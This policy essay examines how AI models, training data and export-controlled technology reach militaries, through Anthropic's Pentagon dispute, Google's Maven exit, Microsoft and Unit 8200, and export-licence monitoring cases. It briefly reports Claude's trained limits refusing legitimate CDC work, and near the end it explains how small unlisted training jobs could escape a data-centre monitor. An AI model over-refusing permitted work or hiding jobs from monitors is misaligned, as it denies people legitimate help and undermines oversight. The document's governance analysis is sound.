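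McCaul's phrase "tied to the Chinese military" depends mostly on the 1260H list. In June 2026 the Pentagon accused Alibaba and Baidu of aiding China's military (The Washington Post, *Pentagon says top Chinese internet firms Alibaba, Baidu are aiding military*, 2026). A listing reflects the Pentagon's judgement of a company but cannot show what the company did with a particular dataset. Tencent asked vendors for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Cybersecurity data could help a military hacking unit, but Tencent could also use it to protect its billion users. No published evidence traces an American vendor's data to a PLA system.

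The House committees' joint report also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. This finding is weak confirmation because the companies that briefed the committees were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). All three use Chinese models, and none is a data vendor.

Few rules apply to the trade in training data. A vendor needs a licence to export controlled technical data, and a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts sales of bulk sensitive personal data to China. Neither rule normally covers a graded set of programming exercises. Hovde wants the Commerce Department's export bureau to monitor the industry, including foreign investment in American vendors. Officials would then at least know who the customers are.

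A more immediate risk for the Pentagon is that the same vendor staff could write exercises for both an air force project and a Chinese laboratory, and reuse what they learned without copying a file. A contract can require separate teams and accounts, forbid the reuse of government material and oblige the vendor to disclose its Chinese customers. An auditor can check that teams and accounts are separate from payroll and access records. Reuse is harder to detect, although the government could plant a few distinctive exercises in its own material and look for them in what the vendor sells elsewhere.

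McCaul would go further and make vendors choose between the American government and Chinese military companies as customers. Whether that works depends on the vendor's revenue. Mercor got only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, so it would lose little by dropping them. But it plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor's Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and might give up the Pentagon as a customer instead.

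## AI companies supplying their own militaries

America's largest AI companies sell to the Pentagon. The military buys openly as a customer, so these sales are not leaks, but they can still surprise the people who built the product or depend on it. The usual barrier is a usage policy, a company's own rules on what customers may do with its product.

### How a commercial product reaches an army

In a subcontract, a defence contractor signs with the military and buys what it needs from an AI company, whose name may not appear in the award notice. A cloud account is simpler still, since a military unit can rent storage and AI services much as a bank does. An integrator sells a platform with another company's model built in, and is supposed to pass on the model maker's terms.

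A company can also change its rules on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI deleted the phrase. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that PLA researchers had used Llama without permission. Employees who joined under the old rules and customers who chose a supplier because of them had no say in the changes.

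### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring commercial AI into military use quickly. Its first task was to build software that could identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal and adapted its image-recognition tools for the project.

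Many Google employees learned of the work only in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it. Google responded that the software flagged images for people to review and that its uses were non-offensive. Executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but according to leaked emails it was worth at least $15 million and could grow to $250 million a year.

About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Google then published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

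Maven continued after the protest ended Google's part in it. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, the data-analysis company, had taken over Google's work. Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the project. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources to help commanders find and choose targets. Palantir won a $480 million contract for it in 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Nobody has published an estimate of how long Google's exit delayed the program, but the delay was probably short because the Pentagon had nine months' notice.

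Google's AI principles lasted less than seven years in their original form. They restricted work on weapons and surveillance but always allowed other military work, and in December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The restrictions were public pledges that no contract enforced, so Google could drop them on its own. It did so in February 2025, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI.

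### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute concerned a foreign army, but it is the best test of what a cloud provider can find out about a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, stored a huge collection of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Leaked files suggested that the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data there, mostly in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. The Israeli military said its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law.

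Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military after earlier reports about it. In May 2025, it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened in the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies supplied. The May finding therefore covered only part of the possible use, and within three months the reporters had found what the review missed.

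For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy. The reviewers did not open the Israeli defence ministry's files, citing customer privacy. They used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages, which showed how much storage the ministry had bought in the Netherlands and that it had used AI services. These records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, but they could not show what was in the recordings or whether a particular call had led to a strike.

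In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the cloud storage and AI subscriptions of one unit in Israel's defense ministry. It kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. If the sources were right, the unit had to move its data and may have lost some tools, but it kept the recordings.

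The outside investigation ended in 2026. In June, Microsoft tightened its human-rights procedures and its oversight of defence contracts, according to *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* (פיאלקוב, 2026). The new checks apply to security customers worldwide, and staff get new channels for reporting concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026). The channels may matter more than the checks, because an engineer who supports an account often knows more about it than the company's lawyers do. But staff have some reason to doubt that reporting is safe, because in 2025 Microsoft dismissed several employees who protested over the contracts.

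### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, which ran on Amazon's servers. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through partners' platforms.

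The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the terms on which Anthropic supplied the U.S. military, most of it undisputed. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed defence users to do things it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with those two limits in force, after 18 months of vetting.

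The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

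On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

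Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company, even on business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. One day later Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

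One of Michael's reasons concerned the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and Michael treated Anthropic's reported inquiry as a reason to distrust it.

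### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company in California, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the Pentagon in public. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. A week later Michael declared that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

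He could say so because of the second law, a 2018 act with a broader definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation 2–1. The majority held that the act covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a product to deny some of its functions, whatever the supplier's motives. The judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not over its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the act as aimed at deceptive and subversive conduct, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

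On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The label stays in place in the meantime.

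Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. In March its chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described early deployments of advanced models tuned for military use.

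The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The removal was delayed because Claude was used in many systems, including the Maven Smart System. Google, whose staff had forced it to leave Maven eight years earlier, is now one of the companies supplying replacements.

### Executives in uniform

Know-how also reaches the military through people. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on adopting technology.

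A usage policy does not restrict what an executive tells the Army in person. The advice can include which tasks a model does badly and how a company organises its engineers, which a sales contract rarely covers. An executive serving as an Army officer can also learn what the Army will want next year, information that rival suppliers would pay for. The Wall Street Journal reported that the officers would not work on projects that could benefit their employers and could not share Army information with those employers. There is no public account of how often any officer has had to step aside. The Army could let its inspector general check this barrier by providing a list of each officer's meetings and recusals.

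A European university that checks Chinese companies for military ties would think it significant if a Chinese firm's technology chief held a PLA commission. If the university ran the same check on Meta, it would now find that the company's technology chief holds a US military commission.

### Usage policies as firewalls

A usage policy can work only if somebody can see a breach and do something about it. The three companies had very different powers.

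| Case | What the supplier could see | What it could switch off | Who supplied the capability next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven | Its own software work, but not military operations | Its own work, when the contract ended | Palantir and others |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Purchases and storage volumes, but it did not open the files | Subscriptions on its own cloud | Reportedly Amazon |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Neither prompts nor uses | Nothing already deployed | OpenAI, Google and xAI |

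Much of the difference comes from where the software runs. Microsoft could disable subscriptions because the services ran in its own data centres, where it can check customers before and after they sign up. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Claude Gov keeps a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. An inspector general or a congressional committee could review them to audit compliance with the two limits without showing classified prompts to a company.

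Limits trained into a model work even when the developer cannot see how a customer uses it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to get the agency a suitable service. Trained limits therefore bind government users, but they also block legitimate work. They were central to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote kill switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot run an old version indefinitely. Anthropic can therefore influence military use, but only slowly, and the Pentagon tests every version before approving it, so it could reject one that refused too much.

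No public evidence suggests that the Pentagon used Claude for either forbidden purpose. This is only weak evidence that the policy worked, because Anthropic would not have known about a breach unless somebody told it.

In all three cases the military found, or reportedly found, another supplier. The Pentagon lost hardly any capability from Anthropic's refusal in 2026, because it kept using Claude, including in the campaign against Iran, while it tested replacements, though the refusal did create months of engineering work. Some agencies kept buying from Anthropic. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the company's newer Mythos model.

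Hegseth's January memo requires an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract, so a successor that wants to keep Anthropic's two forbidden uses off limits will face the same demand. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was describing a competitor, and his memo is not enough to show how much the layer prevents.

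A supplier that still wants limits should put them in its contract with the integrator, along with a duty to report breaches, because the integrator is closer to the user. It should also settle exceptions in advance. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission each time it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is right, that arrangement was poorly designed, because commanders don't want to wait for a supplier during an attack. A contract could instead list the emergencies in which a limit lapses and require a review afterwards.

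American suppliers now also have to consider the financial cost of being designated a supply risk. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and its total losses for 2026 could have reached billions of dollars. Henderson warned that any replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

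### The case for supply

The main argument for unrestricted supply is that the government, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Generals answer to a defence secretary, who answers to an elected president, and Congress and the courts can check all of them, while a chief executive answers to a board. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

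There is also a security argument for supplying the military. Chinese military buyers are already asking for DeepSeek and Qwen models by name, and they would not stop if the American army refused comparable tools. A supplier that might withdraw, or retrain its next model to refuse, also endangers soldiers who depend on it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April the same court had declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war.

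### The case against

Opponents first object to the lack of consent. Google's engineers built image recognition for photographs and searches, and many learned from the press that it was going into drone surveillance. A few resigned, but they could not take back their work. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank have even less say, because they do not vote in the Israeli elections that decide who oversees Unit 8200. The argument from democratic control therefore does not apply to them.

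Accountability is also weaker in practice than on paper, because much military use is secret and the department that wants to use a model is usually the first to decide whether the use is lawful. An "all lawful uses" term gives little protection where the law is out of date. Anthropic made this point about surveillance, arguing that AI changes what a government can learn about its citizens and that a system could collect more about Americans than its user intended. The maker may also understand a model's failures better than the buyer does. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his limits on knowledge of how the models behave, not on a judgement of how the Pentagon runs operations.

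Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Judge Lin's ruling left it free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover, which partly answers Thayer's worry about an embedded company with a veto. They disagree about whether the government may also punish a company for insisting on its terms. The security argument for supplying the military is strongest when a refusal would leave soldiers with much worse tools, but OpenAI, Google and xAI all had models to offer. The accountability argument against supplying it would be considerably weaker if someone outside the Pentagon could inspect the records of use.

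## Licence conditions and on-site monitors

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. A government that licenses an export can check how the buyer uses it, because it can attach conditions to the sale. The exporter's licence application states the item, buyer, site and purpose, and the buyer usually signs a certificate confirming them. Officials then add conditions, such as limits on use, regular reports and a right to inspect. If someone breaks a condition, the government can suspend remaining deliveries, fine the company or ban it from exporting.

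Inspections depend on the earlier steps. An inspector can report a machine in the wrong building only if the licence names the right one.

### McDonnell Douglas's machine tools

In 1992 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for China's military and civil aviation. A year later CATIC began negotiating for machine tools from an Ohio plant that McDonnell Douglas was closing. The tools had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The best could cut metal along five axes at once, and China could not yet mass-produce comparable machines.

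GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that Pentagon officials doubted the stated purpose of the purchase, partly because the buyer, the CATIC Machining Center, did not exist yet. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tools exceeded what was needed to build 40 airliners, and in July 1994 the press reported that China would build only 20. The Commerce Department considered the risk low because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the centre for at least four years and foreign companies sold similar machines.

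On 14 September 1994 Commerce issued 16 licences with 14 conditions, including these:

- CATIC had to store the tools in one place until the centre was ready.
- It could use them only for McDonnell Douglas's civil aircraft, never for military work or military customers.
- Operators could load only approved part designs, and a meter had to record each machine's running time.
- After installation, McDonnell Douglas had to report every quarter for two years, and its staff could inspect the tools at any time.

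The day before Commerce approved the site, the US embassy cabled that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre. Pentagon officials said they never received the cable.

McDonnell Douglas shipped most of the equipment between November 1994 and February 1995. On 24 March, about five weeks after the last shipment, its staff checked the inventory and found six machines at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made military aircraft and cruise missiles and had no part in the airliner program. Five of the machines were still in crates. Workers had begun to install the sixth, a large press for shaping sheet metal, in a new building that had no electricity. The inspection condition worked here because it exposed the diversion before anyone could use the tools.

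The government's response was slower. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for four machines still outside China, and its enforcement office opened a formal investigation only in November, after the Pentagon asked for one. In August McDonnell Douglas applied to leave the six machines at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and the last pieces of the press reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996, about 17 months after the company reported the diversion. The Shanghai factory already had two such presses and had no plans to use a third, so the Pentagon's doubts about the stated purpose were reasonable.

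Other conditions would have revealed little even if the machines had run. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it made. One official pointed out during the review that visiting staff could tell that a part did not belong to the airliner, but not whether it was for a fighter or another civil product.

The penalties took six years to arrive. CATIC's American subsidiary, TAL Industries, had certified that the press would go to a Beijing warehouse though it knew otherwise, according to the Commerce Department's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001). TAL pleaded no contest, paid a $1 million fine and a $1.32 million civil penalty, and lost its export privileges for ten years. Commerce banned CATIC for five years but suspended the ban on condition that CATIC broke no more rules.

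The Commerce Department (2001) announced in November that McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, would pay $2.12 million, the maximum fine for the alleged violations. The Justice Department dropped its criminal charges. Boeing (2001) maintained that the remaining allegations at most made it strictly accountable as the licence holder. The company had valued the tools at about $5 million, but the fine was small compared with the airliner program, which was reportedly worth about $1 billion. The case did not keep CATIC's parent, AVIC, out of Western industry for long. Binder and Northrop report that from 2008 AVIC spent more than $3 billion on about 20 American and European companies.

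### Pratt & Whitney Canada and the Z-10

The engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada never applied for a licence, so it had no licence conditions to break. The United States had banned arms exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and Congress named helicopters in the ban. The Justice Department's *United Technologies Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* describes how the company got around the ban.

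Pratt & Whitney Canada knew from the start of the project in 2000 that the Z-10 was an attack helicopter. When Chinese officials said that a civil version would be developed in parallel, its marketing staff wondered privately whether the civil program was "real or imagined". They also saw a chance for the company to become the only engine supplier for a civil helicopter market that it thought could bring in up to $2 billion.

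Pratt & Whitney Canada delivered ten engines in 2001 and 2002. It decided on its own that they needed no licence because they were identical to engines it already sold China for a commercial helicopter. But Hamilton Sundstrand, an American sister company, had modified the engines' control software for a military helicopter, which made the software a defence article under American law. Pratt & Whitney Canada had six versions of it sent to China in 2002 and 2003 without a licence.

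Hamilton Sundstrand had believed its sister company, Pratt & Whitney Canada, that the helicopter was civil. It stopped work in early 2004, when it learned of a possible export problem, but Pratt & Whitney Canada modified the software itself and kept exporting it until June 2005. The companies told the government only in July 2006, after an investor group had asked their parent, United Technologies, whether the work was legal. They falsely claimed that they had not known the helicopter was military until 2003 or 2004.

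The Chinese army received its first Z-10s in 2009 and 2010. Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty in 2012. The three companies agreed to pay more than $75 million, up to $20 million of which they could spend on their own compliance programs, and to accept an independent monitor for two years.

Officials could have used a conditional licence to check whether the civil version existed, by withholding the software until they saw the civil program's budget, customers and test schedule. A company that decides for itself whether it needs a licence can avoid this check. Someone outside the sales team should therefore make that decision, and the company should give no weight to a partner's claim that a civil version exists until the partner produces evidence.

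### Hughes, Loral and the Long March

American companies began sending satellites to China for launch in 1990, under a policy the Reagan administration had adopted in 1988. The launches were especially risky because China's Long March rockets share boosters with its long-range nuclear missiles and fly from PLA bases. China signed an agreement to safeguard American technology, and the Pentagon sent monitors to the launch sites.

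In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another destroyed Intelsat 708, built by Loral. Both companies helped investigate the failures for insurers. *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the fullest account of what they passed on to China.

Hughes worked with Chinese rocket engineers from February to August 1995. According to the Pentagon, Hughes showed the engineers serious flaws in their calculations of aerodynamic forces on the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. It also taught them to improve their coupled loads analysis, which predicts how a rocket and its cargo will shake and bend together in flight. A single licensing officer at Commerce approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department.

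Loral chaired a review of China's own investigation, which had traced the 1996 failure to a bad solder joint in the guidance system. The reviewers, who included Hughes staff, met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 technical staff without monitors present, and produced over 200 pages of analysis. Loral sent the Chinese a report before asking the State Department, which violated Loral's own policy. When its executives found out in May 1996, the company told the government. Loral denied advising China on how to fix the rocket.

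In a similar case, Lockheed Martin sent the Pentagon a 50-page assessment of a Chinese motor that pushes satellites into their final orbit. The reviewers blacked out all but five pages, but the State Department alleged that the company had already sent unedited copies to its Hong Kong customer, which was partly owned by a Chinese state group.

### The Cox Report and its critics

A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox investigated these cases in 1998. Its nine members, from both parties, unanimously approved the report, and a declassified version came out in May 1999. They concluded that Hughes and Loral had passed on missile design information and know-how without the required licences, and that this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles. According to a government review that the committee cited, the solder joint was a smaller concern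 than what Chinese engineers learned from watching Western specialists diagnose a failure, a skill they could apply to any rocket.

The more cautious Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had built American technology into the missiles it had already deployed, though such use might not show for years. It thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said the transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally", by helping China solve one guidance problem sooner.

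John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that Long March rockets had problems that missiles did not, because they were longer, flexed more and carried larger nose cones. His point weakens the case against Hughes more than the case against Loral, because the Hughes case dealt mainly with loads and the nose cone. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, replied that loads analysis and quality control help both rockets and missiles. The Cox committee itself cleared Motorola of helping China design a device that releases several satellites from one rocket. Critics had feared that the device would help China put several warheads on one missile.

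Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. This was then the largest fine under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). About $6 million of it went to Loral's own export controls. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003. The State Department suspended $12 million of that on condition that the companies spend it on compliance, and required each to appoint an outside official to oversee its work in China. In a joint statement, the companies acknowledged that Hughes should have obtained a licence before sharing any failure analysis with Chinese nationals or insurers (Boeing, 2003).

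### The monitors, before and after

The satellite launches are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of on-site monitors. At first, the monitoring rule covered only satellites licensed by the State Department, so three Hughes satellites licensed by Commerce flew without monitors in 1995 and 1996. After late 1996, the rule also covered satellites licensed by Commerce. For three other satellites, nobody monitored the technical meetings before launch.

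According to the Select Committee, monitors reported "many minor to severe" security infractions where they were present. The committee did not publish a rate of infractions per launch. It found no witness to a transfer caused by poor site security, but warned against concluding that none had occurred. *Launch Site Security in the PRC* (1999), a chapter of the committee's report, describes a man who got a site badge by showing a business card that identified him as an intelligence officer.

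The monitors also had weak powers. The satellite maker paid for the monitors, and one who saw a problem had to raise it first with the company's staff, then call headquarters, where a supervisor might call the company. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who monitored launches until 1998, said that Hughes employees cared more about a successful launch than about security and often discussed sensitive matters carelessly. He said his superiors did not respond to his reports.

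Most importantly, a monitor beside the satellite would not have prevented the transfers in the Hughes and Loral cases, because the know-how passed in meetings after the rockets had exploded. Some of those meetings were in California. In April 1995, while Hughes was working with the Chinese engineers, GAO's *Export Controls* described the satellite controls as the only controls on sensitive exports to China that seemed adequate.

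Congress addressed much of this in a law passed in October 1998. From March 1999 the State Department again licensed all commercial satellites, and companies needed a separate licence to investigate a launch failure. They also had to follow a technology control plan and pay for Pentagon monitoring. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called for monitoring of the preparations, the launch and any failure that followed, and for monitors to have the power to suspend work.

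The new system had almost nothing to monitor. Kan's figures show four commercial launches from China in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. At most one launch therefore took place under the new rules through 2002, which is too few to estimate the breach rate, even if that launch had no breaches. From September 2001, sanctions over missile exports to Pakistan stopped new satellite licences. China also reported no failed launches between October 1996 and October 2003, so the rule on failure investigations was not tested either.

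The monitors' effect is hard to judge because the launches ended. Ending them may also have worked as a firewall, since companies had no more Chinese rockets to help with. By then, though, China had already learned from Hughes and Loral. Cliff and colleagues judged in 2011 that the Long March had arguably become the world's most reliable medium-sized launcher. The two companies' help may explain some of that reliability, but China was also improving its rockets without them.

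An American industry group said that California's satellite makers lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue after the State Department took over licensing. The American share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. Worldwide demand also dropped soon afterwards, so the rules were not the only cause of the industry's trouble. In 2001 the French company Alcatel agreed to supply parts for a new Chinese communications satellite, an early sign of foreign suppliers replacing American ones.

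### Who found the breaches

| Case | Terms | Breach | Time to discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas | 14 conditions, including one storage site and civil use only | Six machines sent to Nanchang, early 1995 | About five weeks, by the company's own inspection | $2.12 million, plus $2.32 million for TAL (2001) |
| Hughes | Commerce licence that did not cover failure analysis | Analysis shared with Chinese engineers, 1995 | About three years, through Congress | $32 million with Boeing, for this and other charges (2003) |
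| Loral | No licence for the review | Report sent to China, May 1996 | Weeks, by its own executives | $20 million (2002) |
| Pratt & Whitney Canada | Arms embargo, no licence sought | Military software exported, 2002–2005 | About four years, after an investor's question | More than $75 million with two related companies (2012) |

On-site government inspectors found none of these breaches. The table omits undiscovered breaches, so the real delays are probably longer. The two quick discoveries came from companies that looked for breaches or whose managers reported what they learned. Both companies still paid penalties, but Pratt & Whitney Canada, which hid its exports, paid much more. That difference gives companies some reason to confess early, though the penalties in all four cases came six to ten years after the first breach.

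### End-use checks

Governments can also send an official to the buyer, before or after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where the licence requires. Such end-use checks need the host country's consent. In 1995 American officials could not visit Nanchang because the Chinese government objected to checks after shipment. When an embassy official saw the tools in Shanghai a year later, they were in more than 100 crates, too many to inspect individually.

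China's commerce ministry still has to agree to each on-site check the US Commerce Department makes there. American officials said in 2022 that the ministry had allowed none for more than two years. Under a policy the department set that October, a company goes on the Unverified List if China blocks a check for 60 days, which makes American suppliers take extra precautions. After another 60 days, the company can go on the Entity List. China began allowing checks again within weeks of the policy.

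Even with full cooperation, officers could check only a small share of licensed shipments. In the early 2020s Commerce had about a dozen export control officers abroad. Suppose, as an invented example, that they could make 100 visits a year in China and that 4,000 licensed shipments were in use there. If they chose at random, each shipment would have a 2.5 per cent chance of a visit in a year and about a 12 per cent chance over five years. Officials can do better by choosing the riskiest buyers, but a buyer who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it.

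### The chip plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make memory chips in China, and Taiwan's TSMC makes processors in Nanjing. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, it gave all three companies temporary exemptions. It made these open-ended in 2023 and 2024 through a status called validated end-user. The government reviews a plant once, and the plant agrees to keep records and accept inspections. Suppliers can then ship approved items to it without a licence for each one.

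In August 2025 Commerce called this arrangement a loophole and withdrew the South Korean plants' status, effective at the end of the year. TSMC soon learned it would lose its status too. Commerce estimated that the withdrawal would bring about 1,000 more licence applications a year. It said it would approve what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In late December, the companies received annual licences for 2026 instead.

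An annual licence gives officials a regular chance to refuse and a list of what each plant should have received. It doesn't put more inspectors in the plant. Commerce published no evidence that any of the three companies had diverted a tool. The best protection may come from the owners. Samsung runs its plant and has good reason to keep its machines and recipes away from Chinese rivals, whereas CATIC bought McDonnell Douglas's tools and diverted them itself. But an engineer can still leave Samsung with what he knows, as the CXMT case showed.

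### What a monitor could see in an AI partnership

An AI partnership could also have a resident monitor, for example in a data centre where a foreign partner trains models on licensed chips. The monitor could check training runs, model weights and access logs.

A data centre's scheduling software lists each training run, who started it, and how many chips it used for how long. An electricity meter provides an independent check, since a centre that draws full power while its schedule is empty is running unlisted jobs. But as with a machine tool, the meter doesn't record what is being made. Small jobs are also hard to detect in the total. If someone used 64 of a centre's 10,000 chips for two days to adapt a finished model to recognise warships, the job would take about 3,000 of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, or 0.04 per cent.

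To catch such a job, the monitor would need to see the code and the data. The McDonnell Douglas licences allowed only approved part designs on the machines. A data centre could similarly run only jobs that the monitor had approved, and keep a copy of the code and a sample of the data for later inspection. The partner may object that this exposes its trade secrets, so the monitor should not work for a competitor of either company and should report only breaches.

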